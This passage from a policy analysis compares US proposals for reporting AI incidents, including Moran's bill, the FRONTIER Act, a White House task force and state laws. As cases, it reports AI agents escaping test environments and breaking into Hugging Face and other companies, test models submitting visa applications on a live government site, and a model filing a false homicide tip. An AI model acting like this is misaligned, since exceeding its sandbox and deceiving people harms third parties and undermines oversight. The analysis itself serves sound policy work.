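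- **Loss of control:** a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators or evaluators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access.
- **Theft of weights:** someone steals a model's weights or makes a credible attempt to, or a model appears to be trying to copy its own weights out of a testing environment.
- **Cyberattack capability:** a model could substantially help attackers damage important software or infrastructure.
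- **Automated AI research:** a model shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up the development of advanced AI, with serious implications for security or safety.
- **Weapons capability:** a model could help people build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that would otherwise be beyond them.
- **Lucky escapes:** one of these events or harms was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it.
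- **Other serious risks** that Commerce adds by regulation.

Despite its title, the bill covers more than incidents. It also covers what Wei and Heim call hazards, such as a model that could help build a weapon but has not done so. The bill treats near misses more narrowly than CSET does. Suppose a model is about to send dangerous instructions to a user. The lucky-escape category applies if the user's internet connection happens to fail, but not if the developer's filter blocks the message. This keeps routine successes of safeguards out of the system, but Commerce would learn less about which safeguards work.

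The bill also exempts some results from tests in which developers set up artificial situations to see whether a model will misbehave. Developers would not have to report loss-of-control behavior that came solely from such a test, as long as the model was not in production use and the behavior did not suggest that it would act similarly in production. The developer would first have to judge what the test result predicts, and developers could reasonably disagree about that.

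Commerce would have to require faster reports when there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. It would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving such a report, and within 30 days of receiving any other report. Developers could file before they knew all the facts and add details later. The maximum penalty would be $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation.

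In return, developers would get a broad safe harbor. The reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. Commerce could still punish late or incomplete reporting.

The developer could still be held liable for the event itself based on evidence from other sources. Suppose a developer reports that its agent broke into a customer's network and deleted files. The customer could not use the report in a lawsuit, but it could use its own server logs.

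The safe harbor has a large exception. Commerce could share reports with other agencies, which would have to observe the same limits, but any agency could still use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. For example, an agency with the necessary power could rely on a report about a dangerous model to order the developer to stop offering it. The order would regulate the developer, but the exception would allow this use of the report because it would be meant to prevent harm. Developers might therefore trust the safe harbor less when an incident is more serious.

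LegiScan, a site that tracks legislation, lists one sponsor for H.R. 9477, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). It shows that the House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) of July 22 revised the reporting system in the June draft. Developers would report critical safety incidents confidentially to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They would have 72 hours from when they had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The public could report through the same channel, but the under secretary would have to review only the developers' reports.

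The definition of a critical safety incident also changed. The June draft covered any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, which could include a user tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. The July text replaced this with harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also added cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Both versions covered theft of model weights and loss of control.

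State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue developers that broke the rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Developers would submit reports through one federal channel, but dozens of officials with enforcement powers might read them. Developers might therefore write more cautiously than they would under Moran's safe harbor. From 2028, the under secretary would also give Congress and the President a yearly summary of incidents that omits companies' names.

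The FRONTIER Act keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, which the under secretary could raise but not lower. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the reporting duty would not apply to those models unless Congress changed the law. Moran's bill allows a more flexible threshold, which Commerce could base on what a model can do.

All three texts put the duty to report on model developers, not on the businesses that use their models. The Duluth landlord would not have to tell anyone that a tenant was in the hospital, and the developer might never find out. Even if the developer did, a sorting error would probably not fit any of the categories in Moran's bill or the FRONTIER Act. These bills would centralize reporting of loss of control, stolen model weights and the most serious dangers, but would leave most everyday harm to existing regulators or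 to no regulator at all.

Other proposals would add reporting channels. In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed a separate program for AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Defense Department that would protect people who disclose them, according to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). A Senate disclosure bill from September would be enforced by the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency.

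The proposals had not led to a general federal duty to report AI incidents by late autumn. On November 30, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no US federal law clearly required companies to report when AI agents broke out of their limits.

### The White House reporting process

On October 9, 2026, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm quickly, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The task force called incident reporting "not optional" but named no penalty. It acted after the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications on a live government website.

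The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. It put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a reporting process. The process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

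On October 16, NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance on control incidents. Within a week, then, the White House had told developers that they must report, and the three agencies had recommended notifying the government. A company that chose not to report might have angered the White House, but neither announcement created a fine like the ones NHTSA can impose.

By November 12, Michael had described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. At the same meeting, the task force discussed how to let banks, energy companies and other critical infrastructure providers report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026).

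That month the task force also recommended reducing duplicative rules and giving companies that report in good faith 12 months of regulatory flexibility. Accounts differ on which companies would benefit. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site, describes the recommendation as limiting the liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. Constantin's account of the meeting connects legal protection only with infrastructure providers. Constantin's account is better evidence of what the task force discussed because it draws on the administration's own statement, but it does not settle which companies the recommendation covers.

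The difference matters because developers and victims know different things. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and breaks into a bank. Protecting the bank would encourage it to reveal the break-in, even if its weak security had helped the agent, while protecting the developer would encourage it to explain why the agent escaped. Under either reading, flexibility from federal agencies would not stop a customer or a state from suing, whereas Moran's bill would keep the report itself out of court.

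The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gave companies some legal protection for sharing information about cyberthreats, but it was due to expire in December 2026. The draft Great American AI Act includes a section that would renew it. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

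## The arguments on each side, tested on real incidents

### The case for a central body

Supporters of a central body argue in four steps:

1. Some AI incidents belong to no sectoral regulator.
2. A fault in one model can cause incidents in several fields.
3. Only someone who sees reports from all those fields will notice the pattern.
4. Therefore, one federal body should receive the reports.

A recent incident supports the claim that separate agencies leave gaps. During a test run by an outside lab, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. No sectoral regulator was responsible for that test.

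The gap may be smaller than it looks, because some of these incidents resemble ordinary security failures. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic on faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If so, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, already has much of the knowledge needed to judge them. But only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and it would be an odd place to report a chatbot's dangerous medical advice. Congress could fill the gap without sending every incident to one agency, by naming an agency to receive the incidents that no regulator covers and leaving crashes with NHTSA and device injuries with the FDA.

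There is also some evidence that related faults appear in unrelated places. OpenAI's agents broke into an AI company and a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system. Anthropic's test models misused websites run by federal, state and local agencies. However, these agents were all either under test or being used by their own developers. A model that failed in both a car and a medical device would be stronger evidence for combining the reports of NHTSA and the FDA.

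CISA's own experience supports the claim that combined reports reveal patterns. On November 9, 2026, it introduced a more detailed form that describes attackers' behavior in a standard vocabulary. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA expects better data to help it connect activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents. But a developer can also find patterns among its own models' failures, as Anthropic did when it sorted a series of unintended actions into four categories. The developer cannot see, however, whether its competitors' models fail in the same way.

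The last step is the weakest. If every agency used a common form and shared its data, analysts could find the same patterns even if no single body received all the reports. The federal database of wildlife strikes already combines reports from many channels. Supporters of a central body can reply that sharing is hard. Agencies have to agree on the form and need legal authority to exchange confidential details, and NHTSA says that federal law bars it from giving such details even to state governments. Congress would therefore have to write data sharing into law, but it wouldn't necessarily have to replace the agencies' own systems.

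### What happened in cyber incident reporting

Cybersecurity shows what can happen when each agency writes its own rules first and the government tries to align them later. In *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*, a 2023 report to Congress, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 reporting requirements in force at 22 federal agencies, with more on the way. According to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a 2026 blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, a single incident at a utility can require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

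Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 to make cyber incident reporting more consistent. Under CISA's rule, companies that run critical infrastructure would have to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. A company could skip the report to CISA if it already had to give another agency substantially similar information in a similar time, and that agency had agreed to share it with CISA.

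This rule is still not in effect. CISA proposed it in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final version. The rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and Mascellino found it still pending on November 10. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting it to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

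Supporters of a central system can cite this history to argue that Congress should set common rules for AI now, before dozens of agencies write their own. Opponents can cite it to argue that a central rule does not remove the older ones, so companies may have to file one more report. The history supports a common form more than it supports a single agency to receive reports, because most of the trouble comes from conflicting definitions and deadlines. If all 22 agencies asked the same questions and accepted the same document, a company could send 22 copies with little extra work.

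### The case for existing regulators

Supporters of existing regulators argue that judging a report takes knowledge of the field, that the regulators can already investigate and order remedies, and that a new reporting duty would add to ones that already overlap.

The White House took this side in its March 2026 legislative recommendations on AI. It urged Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on existing regulators with subject expertise and on industry-led standards. Google made a similar argument in comments to the Commerce Department in 2023. It opposed a "Department of AI" and preferred that a central agency such as NIST advise each industry's regulators.

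Neither document rules out central reporting. A central body could receive and analyze reports without making rules, and Google's preferred arrangement includes a central agency that could run a shared database. The White House has since put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a common process for reports from AI developers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, also leaves room for either design. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) called for timely information to reach "the right sets of actors". The risks it describes range from biological and cyber misuse to loss of control, and one office is unlikely to have the expertise to handle them all.

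Knowledge of the field where an incident happened clearly matters for a crash or a missed tumor, but less so when the main question is why a model behaved as it did. A visa officer can tell that an application is false, but probably not why an AI agent left its practice website to submit it. A good system would send such a report to people who understand visas and people who understand AI agents. Either a single federal system or separate agencies could do this, if whoever received the report first had to pass it on.

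The second claim, about the agencies' existing powers, is the strongest, as Avride's recall after NHTSA's investigation shows. But those powers cover only the products and companies each agency regulates. A developer's internal test involves no car or medical device, so NHTSA and the FDA would have nothing to recall.

The worry about overlap is also justified. A publicly traded power company may have to tell the Energy Department about a cyberattack within hours, and tell investors within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. CIRCIA will add a third deadline, and a separate AI duty could add a fourth if an AI agent carried out the attack. Many commenters on the proposed CIRCIA rule asked for a narrower scope, less burden and closer alignment with other federal rules, according to Mascellino. Leaving AI reporting to existing regulators would not avoid this problem, because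 if ten of them each wrote an AI rule, a company working in several fields could face ten new forms.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

State laws are the main source of reporting duties for the most advanced models in the United States. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

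- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

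New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both shorten the usual deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI notes that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Nobody had died or been injured, so even a complete loss of control would not have met it. No federal law clearly required OpenAI to report the breach either.

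OpenAI reported the breach to the European Union's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether EU law required a report. The law's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission has said that the definition also includes cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance is not binding. OpenAI also published its own report and let METR, an independent AI evaluator, investigate. The public learned a good deal about the breach, mostly because OpenAI chose to cooperate.

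A central federal body using California's definition would not have changed this, because OpenAI would not have had to send it a report. Existing regulators would not have helped either, since none of them oversees a developer's tests. Criminal law is not a substitute, because the main federal hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. Fischer and Presta point out that this requirement is hard to apply when an AI system acts on its own. Representative Moran's bill would probably have covered the breach, because it lists attempts by a model to gain unauthorized access, but OpenAI might have argued that the bill's exemption for artificial tests applied.

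The threshold therefore mattered more than who received the reports. This is a problem for SB 53, which is largely meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's experience can help the federal government design its own policy. But Fischer and Presta found that no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met the threshold by the end of November. If no such events are reported, SB 53 cannot provide much evidence about them.

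### The visa applications and the police tip

Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It sent one visa application in May 2026 and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The applications were incomplete, and the State Department processed none of them.

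In a separate test in July, a model using randomly selected websites reached one that collects tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Although it had no information, it wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. The police criticized the company for taking about two months to detect and report it.

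On October 9, Anthropic published an account of these and similar cases, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company said it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved, and it described the real-world impact as minimal.

| | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July 2026 | May and August 2026 | July 2026 |
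| Who heard from the developer | EU AI Office; the public | State Department; White House; the public | Philadelphia police; White House; the public |
| Clear US duty to report | None | None | None |

Anthropic notified the organizations its models had affected, as a considerate company would without any law. The notice let the State Department discard the applications and let detectives ignore the tip. But neither organization could require Anthropic to change its tests, and neither could have known from its own records that the two events had a similar cause, which was that both tests let a model submit forms on live websites.

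This is good evidence for sharing reports across fields. It is weaker evidence for having a central body receive them, because Anthropic made the connection itself and then briefed the White House. A central body would have been most useful if other developers had found similar problems and kept quiet about them.

The police tip also shows the limits of reporting deadlines. A deadline that runs from discovery would not have started until late September, when the tip was already about two months old. Anthropic probably told the police within the 15 days that SB 53 allows for more serious events, though perhaps not within 72 hours. To shorten the delay before discovery, a rule would have to require developers to monitor their tests or review the records soon afterward. A false tip could do real damage in that time. If this one had named a suspect, detectives might have spent weeks investigating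 an innocent person.

Hoefer argues that the visa applications look like a control incident under the federal guidance, because the model moved from a practice environment into a real government process without being told to. They would not have met California's threshold. They might not fit Moran's bill either, because anyone could open the visa form, so the model may not have gained unauthorized access to anything. Congress could create a central body and still not hear about events like these.

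### GovAI's recommendations

In September 2026, GovAI published seven recommendations for improving the reporting rules of US states and the European Union. The cases above help show what each recommendation would change.

| Recommendation | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Developers would report an agent that almost broke into another company |
| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | All three cases above happened during tests |
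| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | METR's access to OpenAI would not have depended on OpenAI's consent |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Philadelphia police might have known in July that the tip came from Anthropic's model |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Investigators could reconstruct a test months later |
| Try out safe harbors for candid, early reports | A developer could report before its lawyers knew every detail |
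| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Other developers could check their own tests for access to live government forms |

GovAI argues that the voluntary investigations of the Hugging Face breach were useful but too limited in scope to answer some important questions. None of the seven changes requires a single federal body to receive reports. California could make most of them by amending SB 53, and Congress could apply them through one body or several. A common federal rule would still help spread lessons, because a developer in Texas or a hospital in Ohio might never see what California learned.

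### Candor and accountability

A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards did not work. Hoefer points out that this information could be just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor.

Aviation deals with this problem through the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes details that could identify the reporter before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration may not use these reports to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. It can still act on evidence from other sources, but it normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days and meets a few other conditions.

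Suppose a tired pilot climbs above the assigned altitude and no other plane is nearby. The pilot loses little by telling NASA, and if many pilots make the same mistake at one airport, NASA can warn the regulator that its instructions for that airport are confusing. The same approach could work for an engineer who notices that a test agent can reach live websites.

Anonymity would protect AI companies less well than pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers. Even with the company's name removed, readers could probably guess who had trained a model if the report described its size, its tools and the week of its release. AI reporting would therefore depend more on legal protection than on anonymity.

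The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes such protection in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. The paper suggests safe harbors from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system, because developers may otherwise hide information that could be used against them. It would pair these with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which it suggests independent auditors could help detect. The penalties are important because a safe harbor should not excuse omissions like that of Cruise, which left the worst part of its crash out of its reports to NHTSA.

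The objection to safe harbors is that they can deprive victims of evidence. Suppose an AI agent deletes a small company's accounts, and the developer reports that its engineers had known about the fault for a month. If courts cannot admit the report, as under Moran's bill, the company may be unable to prove that the engineers knew, because its own server logs would probably show only what the agent did. Congress could reduce this problem by protecting the report while leaving the developer's original emails and test records available to the courts.

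California's response to the Hugging Face breach shows that a government can act without a mandatory report. The breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. California still sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, and alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* (2026). The lawsuit may lead other developers to investigate incidents thoroughly, or to publish less about them. A narrow safe harbor would give developers more reason to be candid and still let states sue over the incident itself.

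Congress has extended the legal protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 only until December 11, 2026, through a stopgap measure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035. They hope to attach it to the annual defense bill, but a standoff has lasted more than a year (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

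Even if fully renewed, the law would leave out many AI incidents. It protects the sharing of information about cyberthreats and defenses against them, so it might protect a developer that explains how its agent broke into another company. But it would probably not cover a report about a false murder tip that a model sent through an ordinary web form.
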